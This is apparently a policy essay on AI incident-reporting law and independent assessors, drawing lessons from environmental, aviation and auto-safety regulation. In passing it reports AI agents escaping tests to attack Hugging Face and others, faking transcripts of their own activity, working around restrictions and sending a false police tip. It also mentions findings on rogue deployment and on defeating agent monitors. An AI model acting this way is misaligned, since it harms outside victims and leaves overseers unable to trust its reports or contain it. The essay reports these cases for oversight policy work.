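California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require developers to report a "critical safety incident", which they define in the same way. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control of a model count only if they lead to death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the laws define such a risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The last category, which requires no injury, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

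Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, so only the last category could apply. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, and the test was designed to measure hacking, not to provoke an escape. Arnold and Llerena think the increase in catastrophic risk is the hardest part to satisfy. A developer often can't judge that without investigating, and the report is supposed to prompt the investigation. The EPA had the same problem when it needed data on a chemical before it could demand data.

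The European Union's definition has a different gap. Under the AI Act, an incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. Legislators wrote this definition for AI systems with a particular purpose and later reused it for general-purpose models. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* points out that "property" seems to mean physical objects, which would exclude most hacking. California's law expressly includes intangible property, but the damage must exceed $1 billion.

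The European Commission has tried to fill the gap with guidelines that include serious cybersecurity breaches. The code of practice, a voluntary document that developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act, also includes them. Neither document binds the courts. The code's signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

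OpenAI reported the July break-in at Hugging Face to the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. But LawAI found that OpenAI had not reported an incident in May, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. Legal doubt about the definition may explain the difference. Hugging Face had already gone public about the break-in, which probably mattered too.

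LawAI wants California to list events that a developer can observe, such as a model evading its developer's controls, carrying out a cyberattack on its own, or having its unreleased weights stolen. Developers would have to report these events whether or not they caused harm. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues are more cautious in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*. They recommend that mandatory reporting begin with narrowly defined, very severe events and that companies report lesser harms voluntarily, because a broad or vague duty can discourage cooperation or overwhelm the authority with poor reports.

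They are right about vagueness, but severity is a poor way to narrow the duty. Even without a reporting law, the authority will hear about an accident that kills 50 people. A list of observable events can be precise and still include warning signs. The list would need a lower limit, since METR has found that models routinely try to cheat on its hardest tests, and an authority has no use for a report on every attempt. One workable limit would be to require a report whenever a model acts without permission on anything outside its developer's own systems.

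### Near misses and models nobody has released

Such a limit would exclude near misses, such as an escape that the developer stops before the agent reaches anyone else. These should still be reported, because they reveal the same weakness without the damage. None of the state laws requires companies to report them, and the European rules are unclear. LawAI would require a report of any near miss that the developer itself believes is important to public safety. A quarterly list might be enough, and it would let engineers deal with an emergency before writing about it.

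Internal use matters because developers often run their most capable models themselves before anyone else can, sometimes with fewer safeguards. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face incident was one that OpenAI didn't intend to release. The state laws cover internal incidents that meet the strict definition and involve a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It isn't publicly known whether OpenAI's unreleased model exceeded that threshold.

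SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state a summary, normally every three months, of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, and New York's law has the same rule. Because the wording is "any assessment," a company that assesses less has less to report, which is the problem Wagner found with pesticide makers. Arnold and Llerena therefore want the law to set a minimum standard for the assessment.

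The AI Act applies mainly to models on the European market. The Hugging Face attack involved an unreleased model and GPT-5.6 Sol, which went on sale on 9 July, while the incident was under way. LawAI considers that release the most likely reason that the reporting duty applied. If the unreleased model had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a reasonable argument that it did not have to report the incident.

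### Four reporting laws in December 2026

In the following table, the details of SB 53 come from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the statute, and the details of New York's law come from the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The Illinois deadline and penalty come from two Particle News articles about the bill as the legislature passed it, *Illinois passes bill requiring annual third-party audits of frontier AI* and *Illinois passes SB315 requiring annual third-party audits for frontier AI*.

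| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Takes effect 1 January 2027; core duties start in 2028 | In force; the Commission has had enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| What counts | Injury from weight theft or loss of control; mass harm; dangerous deception of the developer | Same as California | Same as California | Serious harm to people, rights, infrastructure, property or environment; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
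| Near misses | Not required | Not required | Not required | Unclear |
| Internal use | Covered if the incident qualifies | Same as California | Same as California | Unclear if no model involved is on the EU market |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination, or from learning facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 to 15 days from awareness, depending on the harm |
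| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| What the public sees | Anonymized yearly summary from 2027 | Anonymized yearly summary from 2028 | Summaries of yearly audits from 2028 | No routine publication of reports |
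| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $3 million per violation | 3% of worldwide yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The California and New York laws shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent. Both require all frontier developers to report, but their penalties apply only to those with yearly revenue above $500 million.

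California's incident reports can contain very little detail. The state asks for the date, the reason the event qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and a "short and plain" description. A developer that learns more later may file an amended report but doesn't have to, and LawAI found nothing in the law that lets the Office of Emergency Services order a technical investigation. Singer's group at the Carnegie Endowment wants California to make sure the state gets enough information about serious incidents (Ziosi).

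California and New York both exempt the reports from public-records laws. This is sensible, because a detailed account of how an agent escaped could help someone repeat it, and a company will write more frankly if its rivals can't read its report. But the public then learns only totals, and California's law doesn't authorize the state to warn other developers with the same weakness. An authority could publish a short notice of each incident within weeks, send the technical details to exposed companies in confidence, and release a fuller account once they have fixed the flaw.

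No federal law fills these gaps. The White House's confidential plan for overseeing advanced models had no process for public incident reports when officials presented it to companies in August, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

### A clock that starts on discovery

Suppose two developers each have an agent that breaks into a stranger's website halfway through a quarter. The first checks its agents' logs every day, discovers the break-in the next morning, and must report it to California within 15 days. The second checks at the end of each quarter, discovers the break-in about 45 days later, and can lawfully report it 15 days after that, about two months after the event. Because the deadline runs from discovery, a developer that never checks its logs doesn't have to report the break-in.

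New York's rule is better because a company can't delay the deadline by putting off a formal decision about whether an incident occurred. The 72 hours begin once the company learns facts that support a reasonable belief that one did. But the deadline still depends on the company learning those facts, and a shorter deadline makes early discovery more inconvenient. The EU's rules for high-risk systems have a similar weakness. Taylor Wessing (2025) explains that their deadlines start when the provider is aware of the event and has found a causal link to its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The provider may send an incomplete first report, which removes one excuse for waiting.

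The simplest remedy is to require detection as well as reporting. LawAI proposes that California require developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, to discourage willful blindness. The European code makes a start by asking signatories to look for incidents in sources such as police reports, the press and social media.

A statute can also start the reporting clock when a careful company would have known of the incident. American rules on leaks of medical records treat a breach as discovered on the first day the organization knew of it or would have known "by exercising reasonable diligence". A company that stops monitoring can't use its ignorance as a defense, so good monitoring doesn't put a company at a disadvantage. But judges have to decide what diligence means for a technology with few settled practices, so the law would work better if it set a minimum, such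 as a weekly automated check of every agent that can reach the internet.

An even easier improvement would be to require every report to state when the incident happened and when the developer first had evidence of it. If the authority published each developer's typical delay between the two dates, slow detection would become embarrassing.

### Who found the harm, and how late

Hugging Face, the victim, detected the intrusion itself. The agents compromised its systems some time after 9 July, and it disclosed the attack on 16 July, within about a week. OpenAI identified itself no more than 12 days after the compromise. That was quick, but it depended on the agents attacking a company that could detect them. LawAI reports that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack and that some faked the transcripts of their own activity, so a developer can't rely on what its agents write about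 themselves.

Anthropic then disclosed on 30 July that Claude had attacked three outside organizations during the company's own security tests. According to harmoniousdiscourse's personal newsletter, *The Courtesy Regime*, Anthropic looked for such incidents because of OpenAI's disclosure. If so, one company's report led another to find harm that might otherwise have stayed hidden. The calculation of a single firm's incentives leaves out this benefit, which is also a strong reason to let authorities pass reports on to other developers.

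A wider search led to Anthropic's October 2026 report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by American government agencies, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site. It took two months to detect and report the incident, and the police called the delay "unacceptable", according to Fortune.

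Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal, and the tip was marked as spam. But the police had little chance of tracing it to an AI test, so the chance of anyone outside the company detecting the incident was close to zero. No law in the table clearly required a report, because nobody died or lost property, and false information in a police inbox is not obviously a cybersecurity breach. A rule covering unauthorized actions outside the developer's systems would have applied, but if its deadline ran from discovery, Anthropic could still have taken the same two months.

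The robotaxi company Cruise failed in a different way, because it knew about the harm almost at once. On 2 October 2023, in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car ran over her, stopped, and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators the next day. Staff played a video of the crash at those meetings but did not mention the dragging, and connection problems kept some officials from seeing the video properly.

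A standing order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety agency, required Cruise to report crashes within a day of notice and to update each report after ten days. Notice included information from any source, even an unproved allegation, so Cruise could not wait for confirmation before reporting. Cruise met the deadlines, but both reports left out the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the dragging from another agency. Three weeks after the crash, the department suspended Cruise's permits, partly because the company had misrepresented the safety of its cars.

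The law firm Cruise hired blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators more than any plan to deceive. But in 2024 Cruise admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation. It paid a $500,000 criminal fine and a $1.5 million civil penalty to the safety agency.

A well-designed deadline therefore doesn't guarantee a good report. An open request for a description, such as California's "short and plain" statement, lets the company decide where its account stops. A form that asked whether the car moved after the first impact would have forced Cruise to disclose the dragging or lie about it. For an AI agent, the corresponding questions would be which outside systems it reached, what it did there, and whether it had acted the same way before.

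### How large a penalty has to be

Cruise's fines were trivial for a subsidiary of General Motors, though losing its permits was not. The worked example shows how large a fine would have to be. Suppose the company has done the study and found the harm. Reporting it brings restrictions that cost $200 million. If the company hides it, there is a 20% chance that outsiders will find the harm, which would cost the company $500 million, so hiding costs $100 million on average. A fine that the company pays only if outsiders expose it would have to exceed $500 million to make reporting cheaper. California's maximum fine of $1 million adds only $200,000 to the average cost of hiding.

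The European maximum penalty, 3% of sales, is the only one in the table on the right scale. It exceeds $500 million for any company with annual sales above about $16.7 billion.

A smaller fine for hiding a harm can work if exposure is more likely. Once a company has found a harm, some of its employees know about it, and they may talk. If that raises the chance of exposure from 0.2 to 0.4, hiding costs 200 on average, the same as reporting, so even a small additional fine makes hiding more expensive. Drafters therefore have good reason to protect employees who report violations, as the California and Illinois laws do. But a large fine for hiding a harm gives the company no reason to look for one, so it can't replace a duty to detect incidents.

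### The EPA's amnesty for withheld studies

Chemical companies have worked under a similar duty for nearly 50 years. Section 8(e) of TSCA, the 1976 chemicals law, requires a company to tell the EPA immediately if it obtains information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a chemical presents a substantial risk. The company makes that judgment itself, much as an AI developer decides whether an incident shows increased catastrophic risk, and both benefit from deciding that they have nothing to report.

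In February 1991 the EPA offered companies the Compliance Audit Program. A company that searched its files and handed over the studies it should have reported would pay $15,000 for each study of effects on people and $6,000 for each other study, up to a total of $1 million. The ordinary maximum penalty was $25,000 a day, so a study withheld for a year could in theory cost more than $9 million. More than 120 companies joined and sent in over 10,000 studies and reports, and 89 of them paid a total of about $22 million.

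The cap was cleverly designed because it gave the companies with the most unreported studies the strongest reason to report them all. A company reached the cap with 67 studies of human effects or 167 others, and paid nothing for any it submitted after that. The total probably overstates how much important evidence the industry had been hiding, because the penalties were low enough that a cautious company would submit any study it had doubts about. Even so, it shows that companies had withheld evidence on a large scale and would release it when the penalty was low and predictable.

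An amnesty can recover only the studies that companies carried out. Companies that expect another amnesty may wait for it, so a legislature should offer one only once, when it introduces a duty or clarifies an old one. Legislatures are at that stage with AI now. A state that broadened its definition of an incident could give developers six months to report earlier events for a fixed, low penalty.

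The amnesty also failed to uncover one of the most important withheld findings. DuPont used PFOA, a long-lasting chemical, to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. In 1981 it tested the blood of pregnant workers and found that the chemical had passed from a mother to her unborn child. It later found PFOA in local drinking water. The EPA learned of this evidence in 2001, 20 years after the blood tests, from Robert Bilott, a lawyer who had obtained company documents while representing a farmer whose cattle were dying.

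The EPA brought a case under section 8(e) and other rules, and DuPont settled in December 2005 without admitting liability. It paid a penalty of $10.25 million and agreed to spend $6.25 million on environmental projects. The EPA called this the largest administrative penalty in its history, but the total was less than six hours of DuPont's sales that year. In 2017 DuPont and Chemours, a company it had spun off, settled about 3,550 claims from residents' lawsuits for $671 million. But discounted at 7% a year, that sum was worth only about $59 million in 1981, when DuPont had to decide whether to tell the EPA.

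### What studies of self-disclosure found

The EPA made leniency permanent in 1995 with its Audit Policy. A company that finds a violation through its own systematic checks, reports it promptly and corrects it can avoid the part of the fine based on the violation's seriousness. Without systematic checks, that part is reduced by 75%. The company must report before regulators or outsiders would have found the problem, and the EPA may still take back any profit from the violation.

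Short and Toffel (2008), in *Coerced Confessions*, found that facilities were more likely to report themselves under the policy if they had recently undergone inspections or other enforcement, or if they had legal immunity for what they disclosed. Stafford (2007), in *Should You Turn Yourself In?*, found the same pattern for hazardous waste, where frequently inspected facilities disclosed more. Cause is hard to separate from selection in such data, since inspectors may visit the plants that have the most to disclose. But the pattern is what we would expect if a reduced fine attracts only companies that might otherwise get caught.

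Stafford also found that facilities that disclosed faced fewer inspections later, and that the reduction was larger for facilities with poor records. A company might therefore report a minor violation to keep inspectors from finding a serious one. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004) give some support to this worry in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, where they found that the typical disclosure concerned a fairly minor matter such as record-keeping.

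Toffel and Short (2011) found more encouraging results in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*. Regulators did shift their attention away from companies that reported their own violations, but those companies went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance, so on average the lighter scrutiny was justified. Some companies may still have confessed strategically, and an authority can guard against this by choosing some inspections at random.

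The finding about inspections matters most for AI because no authority routinely inspects frontier developers as the EPA inspects factories. Without inspections, leniency would probably lead firms to confess mostly minor violations.

### Aviation's confidential reports

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier another airline's crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the crew that crashed. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then set up a system for reporting near misses, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports.

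Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can write to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. Its analysts may call the reporter with questions before they remove all identifying details, return the identifying slip as proof of filing, and add the anonymous account to a public database. They also alert people who can fix an urgent hazard. The FAA can't use the report in an enforcement case. If it learns of the violation another way, it may still record it but waives the fine or suspension, provided the reporter filed within ten days, acted inadvertently and hasn't had another violation in five years. These protections don't cover accidents or crimes.

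The system has received more than two million reports, which shows that people will describe their own mistakes if the body receiving the reports can't punish them. The count can't be used to estimate how common any hazard is, because reporting is voluntary and the waiver attracts people who fear punishment.

The aviation reporting model would transfer only partly to AI companies. Anonymity works for one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but there are so few AI developers that a report of 1,200 agents escaping from a test would identify the company almost immediately. The FAA can also waive the suspension a pilot fears, whereas a developer may be more afraid of new rules and lost customers. The model suits individual engineers better than their employers. A neutral body could collect engineers' accounts of near misses, combine them and publish the patterns, while the company would keep the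 legal duty to report actual incidents.

### Punishing companies that disclosed

Europe now has to decide how to treat a developer that has reported its own failure. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported that the AI Office demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026 about the summer's break-ins. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had already volunteered documents, but the office judged the documents insufficient.

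Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. The Commission has said only that it is assessing the replies. The AI Act's exemption for research is a legal obstacle because both incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

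Several arguments favor enforcement. The suspected violation is a failure to assess or contain the risk, and a company that could avoid the penalty by confessing would have less reason to build a secure sandbox. The victims had no say in the tests, and the attacker's admission would not comfort them. OpenAI also came forward only after Hugging Face had gone public, so it might not have qualified for leniency even under the EPA's policy. Studies of that policy suggest that companies report themselves more when they expect someone to check.

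There is also a serious argument that enforcement discourages disclosure. The two companies facing investigation are the two that disclosed incidents. Other developers run similar tests, and any that have found similar incidents in their logs can see that disclosure may lead to an investigation. Arnold and Llerena warned in July that companies offering information voluntarily would attract more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. The Commission promises that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. That promise gives companies little reassurance if the report leads straight to an investigation of what it describes.

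Varying the discount with the chance that outsiders would have found the incident can partly reconcile the two sides. If that chance is 0.2, a company that stays silent expects to pay a fifth of the full fine, so it gains from reporting only if the discount is more than 80%. The EPA's full waiver would meet that threshold, but its 75% reduction would not. If the chance is 0.9, as it might be when the victim is a technically skilled company that has already noticed the attack, a discount of just over 10% is enough. On this reasoning, OpenAI deserves a modest reduction for the Hugging Face incident, and Anthropic deserves a nearly complete one for the Philadelphia tip, if European law covers such an event. The calculation leaves out lost customers and new restrictions, so the real discounts should be somewhat larger.

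The discount should apply only to the fine. A company that reports a weak sandbox must still repair it, and one that reports the same weakness twice should pay the full fine. LawAI suggests a softer approach, where the AI Office would treat developers that report all their incidents as acting in good faith and would concentrate on monitoring them. But a stated percentage discount would be more useful to a company's lawyers, who have to advise on disclosure before they know how the authority will respond.

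Unreported incidents matter at least as much as reported ones. The Commission sent its first requests for information to providers of the most advanced models around the world, so it can ask developers that have reported nothing what they have found and how they looked. It can also ask OpenAI about the RubyGems incident, which the company didn't report. If the Commission ignored that incident but fined OpenAI over the Hugging Face one, reporting would have cost the company more than staying quiet.

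## Choosing and paying the people who check

An authority that asks a developer how it searched for incidents has to trust the answer unless someone else can check it. An independent assessor is a person or body outside the firm that examines the firm's systems or records and reports its own findings. Laws often require assessors to be "independent" without distinguishing the six decisions that independence depends on: who selects the assessor, who pays, who decides what the assessor examines, who controls the assessor's access, who may edit or delay the report, and who can dismiss the assessor.

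A firm may need only one of these powers to control the result. If it can't choose the assessor but decides which records to hand over, it can leave out the worst ones. If it hands over everything but can switch to a more lenient assessor next year, the current one has a reason to report favorably. The best evidence of how much this matters comes from factories in India.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

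Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to have a yearly audit. An auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. Each plant chose its own auditor and paid it directly, though the rules included some safeguards. The regulator could strike off dishonest auditors, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a plant that filed no audit could lose its water and electricity.

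*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that the researchers ran with the regulator. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (then roughly $480) for an audit, but measuring everything properly at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, some auditors can't have been taking all the readings.

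The researchers took all 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, randomly put 233 of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010, and left the other 240 under the old ones. They assigned each plant under the new rules an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

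To test the ordinary audits' honesty, the researchers also had the colleges repeat readings at some plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. For soot and dust from boilers, auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit, but the colleges found 59% above it. The auditors' figures clustered just under the limit, low enough to pass but not low enough to look suspicious. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

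The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%, though suspiciously many readings still fell just below the limit. Some firms audited plants in both groups during the same season, and they reported more pollution at the plants that couldn't choose their auditor. So the improvement came from removing auditors' incentive to lie, not from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the treatment group than in the control group. Nearly all of the drop was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to how the regulator used its powers. When its own inspectors found readings more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off utilities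 in over 70% of cases. For readings less than 1.5 times the limit, it did so in under 10%. Better evidence therefore changed plants' behavior where it was likely to lead to severe action by the regulator.

### What the experiment leaves open

The experiment introduced random assignment, central payment, repeat readings and higher fees together, so it can't show how much each contributed. The accuracy bonus is a partial exception because it started a year later. Reported pollution in the treatment group jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations just as the bonus began, which suggests that it helped, but the researchers did not randomize its timing.

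They think the parts depend on one another, which seems right. If auditors were paid more but nobody repeated their readings, they could take the money and invent the figures. Even with repeat readings, a reputation for leniency would still help auditors get more work unless they were assigned at random. A legislature that copied only the cheapest part could easily get none of the benefit.

The study has other limits. About 30% of plants filed no audit in a given year under either set of rules. A few very dirty plants in the control group account for part of the measured fall in pollution, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if the most extreme readings are capped. Two years may also have been too short for auditors and the colleges to learn to collude. The researchers put the cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300, but call these figures tentative.

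The greatest difficulty in applying the result to AI is that a second team can measure whether a pollution reading is right, but not whether a model is unlikely to sabotage its developer. An authority can still have a second assessor rerun some of the tests on the same model. It can also plant a fault and see who finds it. Anthropic tried something like this in 2025, when it trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to work out what was wrong. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, failed. The difference also shows how much a developer can influence a result by controlling access.

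### Why a few large clients are dangerous

The threat of disqualification may work less well in AI than in an industry with thousands of factories. Suppose an assessor has several equally valuable clients and finds something bad at one of them. If it reports the problem, it loses that client. If it hides the problem, a second check has a 20% chance of exposing it, and the assessor would then lose all its clients.

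An assessor with ten clients keeps nine if it reports the finding and eight on average if it hides it, so it does better by reporting. With only three clients, it would keep two by reporting and an average of 2.4 by hiding, so it has a reason to hide the finding. In general, the assessor is better off being honest only if it has more clients than one divided by the chance of exposure, which here means more than five. Few assessors of frontier AI will have that many large clients, since there are only a handful of frontier developers.

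An assessor with three clients would need to face a chance of exposure above one in three for honesty to be in its financial interest. Alternatively, the law could stop clients from leaving because of a bad report, so that an assessor would lose no business by being honest, however few clients it had. The calculation leaves out conscience, fines and the assessor's public reputation, which all favor honesty, but people drafting the law shouldn't have to rely on them.

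### Making industry pay without letting it choose

The researchers in Gujarat raised the money for the central pool, so the experiment doesn't show who should pay in the long run. Taxpayers could pay, but it is reasonable to expect the industry that creates a risk to pay for studying it. Three older arrangements made companies pay while limiting their control over the research.

West Virginia residents sued DuPont over PFOA, a chemical used to make Teflon. Under a class settlement that a court approved in 2005, the two sides jointly chose three epidemiologists, known as the C8 Science Panel after another name for the chemical, and DuPont paid for their work. If the panel found a "probable link" between PFOA and a disease, meaning that a connection among the residents was more likely than not, DuPont could no longer dispute in the residents' lawsuits that PFOA could cause that disease. Residents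 gave up their claims over any disease for which the panel found no such link.

The residents' lawyers used settlement money to pay people $400 each for answering a health questionnaire and giving blood, and nearly 70,000 took part. By 2012 the panel had found probable links with six conditions: kidney cancer, testicular cancer, ulcerative colitis, thyroid disease, high cholesterol and high blood pressure in pregnancy. It found no probable link with many others, including type 2 diabetes, stroke and birth defects. Its findings led to the 2017 settlement of the residents' claims.

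The panel took seven years, and some residents died before it finished. It also had to estimate how much PFOA people had drunk decades earlier. A more basic criticism is that the settlement made the panel's verdicts final, so later research could not revive a claim it had ruled out. But that finality probably helped persuade both sides to accept neutral scientists, since each had something to gain from the answer. The model's main weakness as a way of finding harm is that it needs a lawsuit to begin.

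The Health Effects Institute, founded in Boston in 1980, can study air pollution before a dispute arises. The EPA and motor vehicle makers each provide roughly half of its core budget. Both can suggest topics, but the institute's research committee chooses the scientists, and a separate committee that had no part in choosing them reviews the results. The institute publishes the results whether or not they suit its sponsors.

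Its most important test came after 1997, when the EPA set limits on fine particles in the air. The agency had relied heavily on two studies, one of six American cities and one of American Cancer Society volunteers, that linked these particles to early death. Industry groups demanded the raw data, but the researchers had promised the participants confidentiality. So they gave the data to the institute, which hired an outside team to repeat the analysis. In the study of six cities, the original researchers had found a 26% higher death rate in the most polluted city than in the least polluted one. The new team found 28%. For the Cancer Society volunteers, the original figure was 17% and the new one was 18%.

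The reanalysis took until 2000, and it didn't end the argument. Opponents of the limits kept calling the studies "secret science" because the public still could not see the raw data. People worried about pollution also have reason to be wary of an institute that gets half its money from vehicle makers, though in this case it confirmed a result those makers disliked. Either sponsor could cripple the institute by withdrawing its share, so the arrangement works best when both need findings that the other side will believe.

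A 2003 Italian law requires drug companies to give the national medicines agency 5% of what they spend promoting drugs to doctors. Part of the money pays for drugs for rare diseases, and part funds independent research on questions that companies have little reason to study. Between 2005 and 2007, the agency funded 151 studies with about €78 million, averaging a little over €500,000 each.

One of the trials it funded, ShortHER, compared nine weeks of the breast cancer drug trastuzumab with the usual year of treatment in about 1,250 women. The drug's maker had no commercial reason to find out whether patients could manage with much less. After five years, 85% of the women on the short course were alive without a recurrence, compared with 88% on the long one. The trial therefore failed to show that the short course worked as well, although women on it had about a third as many heart problems.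 An independent test can thus make a company's product look better than its critics expected.

The trial's results did not come out until 2018. The Italian program had small budgets compared with commercial drug trials, many of its studies recruited patients slowly, and the agency's calls for proposals became irregular after the first few years. A levy guarantees that companies pay, but officials may still spend the money slowly or avoid the most awkward questions.

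For AI, a levy could be tiny and still support several teams of assessors. A levy of 0.1% of yearly sales would raise $30 million from a developer with sales of $30 billion. A small developer with sales of $5 million would owe $5,000, though it would be simpler to exempt it. The money would have to go to a body that the developers don't run, and the amount should not depend on what the assessors find.

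### METR's staff inside Anthropic

The nonprofit METR has done the most extensive outside assessments of frontier developers so far. It relies mainly on donations and has not charged developers for its evaluations, so it depends on those companies mainly for access.

That access grew during 2026. In a pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought the models write while working on a problem. The companies also shared information about how their staff used the models. METR concluded, according to its *Progress Report* (2026), that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without human knowledge. Separately, a METR employee spent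 three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its agents, and METR reported several new weaknesses.

METR has also criticized Anthropic's reasoning in a review, published in May 2026, of the part of the company's February risk report on AI speeding up AI research. METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff. METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and thought it revealed little about the overall risk. It also thought the argument overlooked that research could accelerate substantially before AI took it over completely.

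Much of Anthropic's case rested on internal tests and monitoring that the public could not see. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with the company, but its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* did not assess whether leaving the evidence out of the report was appropriate. An assessor in that position can criticize the company's argument without being able to tell readers whether the missing evidence would have changed it.

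In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. It can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators get less access and have more limited rights to publish.

The first major result, published on 5 November, was METR's assessment of how fast research at Anthropic was accelerating. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with the research probably explained most of the change. It also found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The assessor's less flattering account was therefore public before the company's announcement, though the timing doesn't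 prove that one caused the other.

However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, because it might help other developers speed up. This concern is serious, since a detailed account of what makes AI research faster could start the kind of race that Ding models, where a warning makes rivals work harder. But the redaction means that readers have to trust METR's estimate without seeing its main support, and that the company being assessed decided how much of that support they would see.

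A legislature could protect secrets without giving the developer the final say over redactions. The full report would go to a public authority, which would rule on disputed redactions. The assessor would also have to state publicly whether the redacted material supports or weakens the published conclusions. METR did something similar in its pilot, stating that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions apart from exceptions noted in the report.

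Anthropic compared the six METR employees to resident bank examiners. Both work on site, but their powers differ. The federal agency that supervises national banks employs the examiners and charges the banks for them, and a bank that dislikes an examiner's findings can't end the arrangement. Anthropic can end its arrangement with METR, since no law requires it to let METR stay. But METR can publish, whereas bank examiners' reports are confidential.

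### Other assessors and government institutes

In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Four assessors are harder to influence than one, but if each has a different subject, none will repeat another's measurements, and all of them will miss any danger outside the agreed scopes. OpenAI and its assessors could fix this cheaply by having two teams examine the same question without sharing results until both have finished.

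The scope of an investigation also matters after an accident. METR published what it called a brief independent investigation of the Hugging Face incident, covering the agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration. That is useful to engineers, but a regulator also needs to know which managers approved the test, what warnings they had and why the containment failed. When an airliner crashes, a government board with legal powers asks such questions of everyone involved, including managers. Someone investigating an AI accident without those powers has to rely on the company's willingness to answer.

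Taxpayers fund the UK government's AI Security Institute, which employs its own researchers, so their pay doesn't come from the developers whose models they test. The institute has tested models from several leading developers, sometimes before release, but developers give it access voluntarily, so it has to stay on reasonable terms with them. Ministers can also change its scope. In February 2025 they changed its name from the AI Safety Institute and announced that it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. A government that is courting investment from AI companies also has reason to prefer some findings to others.

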